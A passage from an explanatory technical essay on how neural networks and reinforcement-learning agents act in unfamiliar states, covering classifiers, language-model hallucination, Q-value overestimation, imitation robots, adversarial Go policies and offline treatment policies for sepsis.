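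The other network was an ordinary classifier, trained to predict the correct class. Because abstaining is never the correct class, the network's constant output gives abstaining no probability, and the network almost never abstained, no matter how strange the image was.

On four datasets, both agents earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the classifier. Its rewards also came fairly close to those of a third agent, whose confidence the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar images. The classifier was a weak baseline, since a designer could simply make it abstain whenever its confidence fell below 80 per cent. Still, the experiment shows that the loss function alone can make two networks with similar results on familiar inputs act very differently on unfamiliar ones.

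The delivery robot would get this protection only if the cautious action had the best average in its log. With the averages in the table above, the same drift would make it turn left in the courtyard and go down the steps.

### Language models and unfamiliar questions

Language models also fall back on a constant output, but a different one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues worked with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). Fine-tuning is a second round of training, on examples of a particular task. Some of those examples cover things the model never learned about in the first round, so it can't connect the question with the answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning which answers tend to go with questions it doesn't recognise.

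The researchers tested this by changing only the unfamiliar examples in a multiple-choice test. In one version, the right answers to these examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and the model's probabilities on new questions it didn't recognise approached 25 per cent for each letter. In the other version, half the answers were B and half were C, and the probabilities approached 50 per cent for each of those two letters.

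They did the same with trivia questions. When they labelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random examples, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity.

With reinforcement learning, the model's behavior on unfamiliar questions depended on the reward. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four letters averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was better, and the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. The model penalized for abstaining comes closest to uniform choice, because no letter was better than another on average and abstaining scored worse than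 guessing.

Each of these models makes a single decision per question. Kang, Wallace and colleagues also trained reward models, which developers use to train other language models. They found that overestimating the reward for unfamiliar answers did more harm than underestimating it. Overestimates are also more harmful than underestimates for agents that estimate action values.

### Overestimated values for untried actions

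Untried actions in familiar states can lead to much larger errors, because Q-learning's updates favour actions whose values the network overestimates. Suppose three untried actions are each worth 5, and the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the three estimates averages about 6.7, which is 1.7 too high. If every update adds an overestimate of 1.7 for the next state, and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimates end up too high by 0.9 × 1.7/(1 − 0.9), or about 15.

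In a test described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly refits its value estimates to a fixed dataset, scored only 24.7 per cent. The survey attributes the low score to overestimates of the value of untried actions, which compounded over 200 rounds of updates. Two offline algorithms that keep such estimates low, CQL and a version of IQL, scored about 92 per cent.

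This is consistent with the drift toward a constant. A familiar state is a familiar input even when an action is untried there, so the signal stays strong, but no label has corrected the output for that action. The labels in Q-learning also contain the network's own estimates, whereas those in the image experiments were fixed. When the action is an input to the network, as with a steering angle, searching for the action with the highest estimate resembles searching for an adversarial image. If the errors spread widely enough, the constant that the outputs drift toward will also be too high.

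### Tests on game-playing and walking agents

The evidence for drift comes from tests of classifiers, regression networks and language models that give one answer at a time. None of these tests covered a model whose answer determines its next input, as an agent's action does.

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, to train agents on four levels of the platform game CoinRun. They then compared the entropy of the agents' choices in states from those levels and in states from new ones. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely. If unfamiliarity makes agents choose uniformly, a randomly picked state from a new level should nearly always have higher entropy than one from a training level. For the eight agents that had mastered their training levels, this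 happened in a median of 63 per cent of such pairs, where chance would give 50.

Policies saved after a single training update scored higher on this measure, at 74 per cent. That counts against the idea that training lowers a policy's entropy in visited states and leaves it high elsewhere. The measure also records only which state has the higher entropy, so even 100 per cent would not show that the choices were close to uniform.

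Agents with value networks have failed in a more distinctive way. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained deep Q-networks to play Amidar, a maze game in which the player scores by covering line segments. They then started the game in situations that could not occur in training, for example with a few segments already filled or the player in a new place. The agents mostly stood still, and often the game ended before they had covered a single segment. An agent choosing uniformly among five movements would not behave this way. The result fits the prediction that a value network takes the same action in every unfamiliar state, but it does not prove that the action values had drifted toward their averages.

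The networks also overestimated the value of every kind of unfamiliar state in the study. Drift toward an average could cause this too. If a typical state is worth 10 but an agent that stands still in an unfamiliar one earns 1, an estimate near 10 is much too high.

However, overestimation isn't universal. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), Lan, Zhang and Hsieh had one trained agent start controlling a simulated walking robot, then handed control to another mid-run. The second agent took over in a state that a competent agent had reached but that was usually new to the second agent. On the humanoid robot, PPO agents failed from 81.6 per cent of the states that other PPO agents had produced, while those other agents failed only 3.9 per cent of the time. Agents trained with SAC, which rewards varied actions during training, failed 38 per cent of the time. On a four-legged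 robot, which balances easily, nearly all the failure rates were below 10 per cent.

The SAC agents' value estimates were lower in states taken from other SAC agents. They averaged about 590 in an agent's own states, 305 in other agents' states from which it went on to succeed, and 103 in those from which it failed. Drift toward the value of the agent's usual states would have kept the estimates near 590. They could still have drifted toward the average over all its training data, which may be much lower because an agent falls often early in training.

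### Robots that repeat their demonstrations

In unfamiliar states, robots trained by imitation often repeat a movement from their training data rather than choosing uniformly or averaging. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. The arm used a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements that suits the camera image. When the researchers put the cup between two training positions, the arm reproduced one of the recorded sequences almost exactly instead of blending the two movements. When shown pictures of a cat or a dog, it still reproduced a recorded sequence, usually from the same one or two.

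These fallback sequences are as predictable as a constant, but the best constant answer for a policy of this kind would be a random draw from all 30 demonstrations. He and colleagues conclude that the network works like a lookup table, matching each image to the nearest one in its training data. They built an actual lookup table that performed about as well in less than 1 per cent of the computing time and could raise a warning when the nearest training image was too far away.

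Larger robot models have the same problem. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements, and several of them complete more than 90 per cent of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed these tests by moving objects, replacing them or rewording the instructions. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, a model still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When the instruction was replaced with random letters, the model made nearly the same movements as before. For two of the three models tested, success fell to zero once an object had moved more than a short distance.

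By November 2026, more varied training data had improved these results considerably. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that six earlier models averaged between 0 and 11 per cent success when objects moved or the task changed. The 11 per cent may be too low, because the score on changed tasks depends on which instruction the model receives. The paper's own model averaged 55 per cent after training on about 130,000 demonstrations with the objects rearranged at random. It also receives a list of object positions. Shuffling the positions in that list without changing the camera images cut its success rate on one group of tasks from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, so it was relying on where the objects were rather than on a memorised path.

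ASPIRE, in which a large language model writes and debugs a separate program for each task, reportedly had high success on the same changes. The policy described in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time when the robot started from a shifted position, though new camera angles and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult. An unfamiliar state therefore doesn't always trigger a fallback, because a network that has learned the features that matter may still choose well.

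### Go programs and deliberate attacks

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself, so it had little practice in positions that neither side would normally create. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker lures KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. Although the attacker loses to human amateurs, it won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without searching ahead, and 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

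KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training data. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker of the same type still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, which examined about 65,000 positions per move.

The attacker wins by repeatedly provoking the same kind of blunder, which works only if KataGo's replies are predictable rather than uniformly random. But Wang and colleagues had trained their program to find these positions, much as an attacker calculates an adversarial image, and the drift toward a constant also fails to occur with adversarial images. The result shows how badly a very strong agent can err, though an agent that reaches an unfamiliar state by accident may behave differently.

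### An experiment that would settle the question

No study described here measured the probability of every action as states became steadily less familiar. Success rates don't show which actions an agent chose, and neither does entropy, which is the same whether the probabilities of three actions are 70, 20 and 10 per cent or 10, 20 and 70 per cent.

An experiment could settle the question by training agents with imitation, Q-learning and policy gradients in a game with a few distinct actions. Some actions would appear more often than others in the training data, and a less common one would have the highest average value, as in the robot's table of predictions. In unfamiliar states, an agent that chose uniformly would take each action equally often, one that drifted toward action frequencies would favor the common actions, and one that drifted toward average values would favor the action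 with the highest average. An agent that copied the nearest recorded state would choose differently depending on which state that was.

Researchers would test the agents in recorded states with increasing noise, in new levels, and in states that other agents had reached. They would keep adversarial states separate, and they would have to measure how unfamiliar a state is independently of how random the agent's choices are. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does this to predict robot failures, using one score for how unusual the robot's recent observations are and another for how uncertain its actions are.

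The researchers would then change the action frequencies in the data and retrain, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues did with the letters B and C. If an imitator's choices in unfamiliar states followed the new frequencies, the training data would be the cause. If its three action probabilities approached one-third after each retraining, it would be choosing uniformly. To test the value networks, the researchers could also force each action in turn from the same unfamiliar state and compare the actual return with the network's estimate.

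## Whether averages from visited states hold in unvisited ones

An agent that relies on averages from visited states chooses well in an unvisited state only if the action with the best average also works there. How likely that is depends on why the state is missing from the data.

### Chance, avoidance and change

Sometimes a state is missing from the data by chance. Suppose the door-opening robot works in a building with 1,000 doors and logged 900 of them, chosen at random. As before, pushing worked on 60 per cent of tries, ringing on 50 per cent and waiting on 20 per cent. The other 100 doors are also a random sample of the building's doors. If success rates for pushing vary between doors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over those 100 will usually be within 3 percentage points of the average over the logged doors, so the robot has good reason to use the logged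 average for them.

In practice, nobody chooses the visited states at random, and a log is more likely to miss states that rarely come up. This doesn't bias the averages if a state's rarity is unrelated to which action works there, but it would if, for example, rarely used doors had stiff hinges and needed a harder push.

A state can also be missing from the data because the behaviour policy avoided it. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* makes a similar distinction for actions, counting an action as out-of-distribution when the behaviour policy does not choose it in that state, not simply when the dataset happens to lack it. An operator may have avoided the third floor only because they had no errand there. But if they stayed away because something there goes wrong, they had a reason to expect that the usual action would fail.

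Finally, the environment may have changed after the logging ended, so that formerly optimal actions are no longer optimal, as Ni and colleagues note. Suppose the log holds 2,000 pushes, 60 per cent of them successful, and the owner then opens a new wing where pushing works 5 per cent of the time. A robot that meets each new door once and keeps a single running average would need about 445 more pushes before that average fell below the 50 per cent for ringing. If it kept a separate estimate for the wing, starting from the old average with the weight of ten pushes, three failures would be enough.

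### A reversal at the doors the operator avoided

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 doors are ordinary and 100 have an alarm that usually locks them when somebody pushes. A careful operator knows which doors these are and never sends the robot there. The robot's sensors don't detect the alarm. The success rates, in per cent, are:

| Type of door | Push | Ring | Wait | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
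| Ordinary | 60 | 50 | 20 | 43.3 |
| Alarmed | 5 | 50 | 20 | 25 |

The operator left alarmed doors out of the log. Pushing has the best record at the ordinary doors in the log, so the robot pushes at every new door. At an alarmed door, pushing gets it through one time in 20, while choosing an action uniformly at random would get it through one time in four. Pushing is still the best single action over the whole building, with a success rate of 54.5 per cent.

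To compare the two rules, count the loss as the best action's success rate minus that of the rule. Pushing loses nothing at an ordinary door and 45 points at an alarmed one. Uniform choice loses 16.7 and 25. If x is the share of alarmed doors among the unvisited ones, the expected losses are equal when

45x = 16.7(1 − x) + 25x,

which gives x = 0.45. Borrowing the average is better below that share and worse above it.

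A more thorough log raises the share. If every unvisited door is equally likely to come up next, the results are:

| Ordinary doors in the log | Alarmed share of unvisited doors | Success when pushing | Success with uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 18% | 50% | 40% |
| 810 | 53% | 31% | 34% |
| 900 | 100% | 5% | 25% |

Once the log covers more than 780 ordinary doors, uniform choice does better. Most gaps in a short log are accidental, but a door still missing from a nearly complete log is probably missing for a reason. More data therefore improve the average but make it a worse guide to the states that remain unvisited.

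Ringing is a better response to this problem than uniform choice. It does at least as well as either rule in every row, but nobody could learn that from the log alone.

### How often the average has to be right

The same comparison works for any number of actions. Suppose each state has one right action out of K, and every wrong action loses the same amount c. Let q be the share of unvisited states in which the action with the highest average is the right one. Borrowing that action then loses (1 − q)c on average, while choosing uniformly at random loses c(K − 1)/K, so borrowing does better when q is greater than 1/K.

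The average can beat uniform choice even if it is often wrong. With three actions, it can be wrong in three states out of five. With 25, it needs to be right only slightly more than 4 per cent of the time. In the earlier model of doors that differ by chance, pushing was the best action at about two-thirds of new doors, well above the one-third expected from uniform choice.

The bar rises when the borrowed action is the dangerous one, as it may be in a state that the operator avoided. Let its cost be D wherever it is wrong, and let every other mistake still cost c. The borrowed choice loses (1 − q)D. Uniform choice loses

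q(K − 1)c/K + (1 − q)[D + (K − 2)c]/K.

Setting the two equal gives the break-even share:

q\* = [(K − 1)D − (K − 2)c] / [(K − 1)D + c].

For three actions, this comes to:

| Cost of the borrowed action when wrong, relative to other mistakes | Share of states in which the average must be right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

With the largest cost, neither rule is attractive, since uniform choice also takes the dangerous action a third of the time.

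A designer can estimate q by hiding each logged door in turn, computing the averages from all the other doors, and checking whether they favour the action that worked best at the hidden one. This estimate is sound for doors missing by chance, but it doesn't cover alarmed doors, because the log contains none. Hiding a whole floor, or the last three months of the log, comes closer to the harder cases. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends splitting medical records by hospital and by date because random splits conceal differences between institutions and changes in practice.

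### Experiments that withhold states

The most direct published test appears in *RAD*, whose agent plans its way back to successful recorded trips. The researchers took logs of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and removed every trip that entered the bottom-right region. They trained agents on the rest, then started them inside that region. In a second version, they kept 20 per cent of the region's data. The figures are the percentage of runs that reached the goal:

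| Maze | Region's data kept | Four existing methods | Simple lookup of a nearby state | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | None | 0 | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Medium | 20% | 0 | 15.6 | 52.2 |
| Large | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 20% | 0 | 20.0 | 47.8 |

Two of the four existing methods score zero in these mazes even with all the data and the usual starting points, so their failure here is not evidence of how they handle unfamiliar states. In ordinary runs in the medium maze, DiffuserLite, the planner on which this version of RAD builds, reaches the goal 78 per cent of the time and CQL about 66 per cent, but neither ever succeeded from the withheld region.

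RAD's results support selective borrowing from recorded states. The agent did much worse when it looked up a state that was merely nearby than when it chose one that was also reachable and on a successful trip. In the large maze with no local data, nothing helped, probably because no useful recorded state was near enough. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on having good targets in the data.

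The test has limitations. Removing whole trips also deletes what those trips recorded elsewhere in the maze. The comparison doesn't include agents trained on all of the region's data and started from the same places, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from missing data and how much from a harder start. Most importantly, the researchers chose the region themselves, and walking works the same way there as everywhere else. The missing data therefore most resembles data missing by chance, though a solid block is harder for agents to handle than scattered gaps.

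In another test, the same researchers trained agents on one dataset and started them from states in a different one. They tested three simulated robots and used the usual scale, where 0 is a random agent's score and 100 is an expert's. RAD scored 90.2 on the hopping robot, against 63.6 for the best alternative, and 85.8 against 78.6 on a two-legged walker. On the third, a running robot, RAD scored 39.2, while an older method, MOPO, scored 62.3.

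It isn't clear how unfamiliar these starting states were. They came from a random policy, but the training data recorded everything another agent did while learning, including its clumsy early attempts, which may have reached similar states. MOPO's score on the walker was 39.0 from the usual starts and 78.6 from the new ones. Either the new starts were no harder or the two figures come from different set-ups.

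Tests of "stitching" are easy to confuse with tests in unvisited states. Jiang and colleagues built a maze log from two kinds of trip. One reached the goal by a detour, and the other set off on the short route but stopped halfway. Their agent learned to combine them into a better route. The starting point was in the log, and the experiment tested whether the agent could join recorded pieces. The researchers also compared agents in states outside the data, but only through pictures of the resulting movements.

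Nguyen and Yoo (2025), in *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, instead compared agents' actions with an expert's. They trained their method and an older one on two datasets from mediocre policies for the simulated running robot, then measured the mean squared difference between each method's actions and the expert's in states the expert had visited. The errors were 0.458 for their method and 0.462 for the older one with the first dataset, and 0.560 and 0.582 with the second. These differences of about 1 and 4 per cent come from a single robot, and they report no measure of variation between runs for this comparison.

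The measure also tracks performance poorly. The first dataset had the smaller difference in error but the larger difference in score (63.8 against 51.1, compared with 51.2 against 47.8 on the second). An agent can copy an expert closely and still fail, or succeed by acting differently. Suppose an expert avoids a pillar by steering fully left, which counts as −1. Steering fully right, at +1, also avoids it but has a squared error of 4, while driving straight into the pillar, at 0, has a squared error of 1.

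A score from a withheld start measures consequences, but it combines the first choice in the unfamiliar state with everything the agent does after returning to familiar states. None of these tests included an agent that used a plain average for each action in the withheld states, or one that chose uniformly there, so they don't measure q.

### Treatment policies learned from hospital records

In medicine, an algorithm often has only averages over past cases to rely on. Researchers have worked most on sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but too much of either does harm. The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it divides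 each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests a dose of each treatment.

Those states are clusters of similar patient records. The system assigns every new patient to one of these clusters, so it never encounters a state with no records. A patient unlike anyone in the records gets the recommendation for the nearest cluster.

Grouping can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. In this constructed example, 1,000 patients share a state, but the doctors can see that 200 of them are much sicker, and they treat most of those:

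| Patients | Survived with vasopressors | Survived without |
|---|---|---|
| 800 mildly ill | 76 of 80 (95%) | 684 of 720 (95%) |
| 200 severely ill | 96 of 160 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 172 of 240 (72%) | 700 of 760 (92%) |

The drug raises survival by 20 percentage points among the severely ill and makes no difference to the others. But treated patients die far more often in the pooled figures, so an algorithm trained only on the pooled state would learn to withhold the drug.

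Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this bias toward too little treatment in policies learned from 21,189 intensive-care stays. To reduce it, they weighted each patient measurement by how closely it tracked treatments and outcomes, then formed 200 states from the weighted data. Within these states, patients with and without septic shock had received more similar doses than in states formed without the weighting, which suggests that the weighted states captured more of what the doctors had acted on.

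Some bias may remain in Liu and colleagues' estimates of the value of four policies. The learned policy scored best, and choosing uniformly at random among the 30 possible dose combinations scored worst. But the doctors' actual treatment scored no better than a policy of no vasopressors and almost no fluid, and it is hard to believe that intensive care does so little good. All four estimates come from the same records, so any confounding in those records affects the whole ranking. The system does mark doses that never appear in a state's records as "unobserved", so doctors can see which doses lack evidence.

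Doctors' choices about whom to treat can also bias a policy in the other direction. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, the learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them in only about 40 per cent of such states, and less often still in the last ten hours. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the algorithm and when they tested it on other patients, so they concluded that overfitting was not the cause. But if doctors stopped treatment because they judged it could no longer help, untreated patients would have the worst outcomes in any sample from the same hospitals, and every algorithm would produce the same pattern.

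In a review of the field, Zhao writes that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures, and that a learned policy may recommend rare actions where the data are thinnest. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts an earlier criticism that explains why. Among severely ill patients, common treatments have consistently poor results because most of these patients do badly, while a rare treatment may look good after a few lucky cases.

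Pessimism about rarely tried actions helps with overestimates from a few lucky cases, but not with selection bias. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* makes this point about its own policy, trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL). In the example with 1,000 patients, 240 received the drug, so a penalty for scarce data would hardly change the misleading comparison.

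Researchers can rarely check such policies by trying them, so they usually estimate the policies' value from the same records. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to stays in which the doctors did what the new policy recommends. *EHR-MPC* (2026) notes that these estimates vary widely when the policy differs substantially from what the doctors did. Suppose a policy gives one firm recommendation per block and agrees with the doctors half the time. Stays in the data that Liu and colleagues used average about 16 decisions. If every stay had 16 and agreements were independent, the chance that any of the 21,189 stays matched the policy throughout would be only 28 per cent.

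*Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* therefore recommends reporting the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information. It also recommends that policies abstain wherever past doctors' behaviour offers no support, but says nobody has tested these requirements for heart-pump decisions. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also measures how often its policy agrees with the doctors. This measure has the same weakness as comparing a robot with an expert, because a policy that copied the doctors exactly would score perfectly whether or not it helped patients.

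A hidden factor can account for the result of even a large study. *ABC'S of AI* examines a 2025 model for timing vasopressin in more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. Patients whose treatment followed the model had lower odds of death, with an odds ratio of 0.81. The square root of 1/0.81 is 1.11, and 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46, so a factor missing from the analysis could explain the whole result if its risk ratio with both the treatment and the outcome was 1.46. Severity of illness could easily have an effect of that size.

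Change over time adds to the uncertainty. The AI Clinician's training records date from 2001 to 2012, and medical practice has changed since. Zhao adds that a model that is accurate for a hospital's current patients may become unreliable once its recommendations change the states patients reach.

Trials could settle much of this, but there have been very few. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline learning published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their policies prospectively in people, two tested them in simulation, and the other 45 used only historical data.

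### A fair comparison of the rules

A simulated building would allow researchers to test all the rules for unvisited states under the same conditions. They would withhold the same 400 rooms from the log every time and vary only the reason:

- **Chance:** the rooms follow the same pattern as the rest of the building, and the log skips them by lottery.
- **Avoidance:** the usual best action fails in many of these rooms, and the operator, who can see a warning sign that the agent can't, stays out.
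- **Change:** the rooms follow the usual pattern while the operator is logging, and the builders refit them afterwards.

Each version would have two forms. In one, a mistake delays the agent by a minute. In the other, a mistake damages the robot, and the damage carries over into later episodes.

All the agents would use the same value estimates for visited rooms and differ only in how they act elsewhere. One would choose actions uniformly at random, and another would use a separate average for each action. A third would copy the operator's policy, in one version using the operator's actual program and in another using an estimate from the log. A fourth would ask a person, with a realistic delay and a penalty for each question. A cautious agent would penalise routes into unfamiliar rooms, and an exploring agent would try untested actions and remember the results.

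Some trials would start inside the withheld rooms and others at the front door. An agent that avoids unfamiliar rooms can show its advantage only from the front door, while the other agents differ mainly once inside. The researchers would also train every agent on the complete data and start it from the same places, the control that RAD's maze test lacks.

The researchers could measure q directly because the simulator contains the true value of every action. With 400 rooms and three actions, the standard error of a share near one-third is about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to tell whether the averages beat choosing uniformly at random in each version. They would also report the worst 1 per cent of runs to show rare damage.

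Finally, they would run everything twice, once with only the log and once with the log and a note of why each room is missing from it. The difference would show how much it helps to record where an operator refused to go as well as where the operator went.
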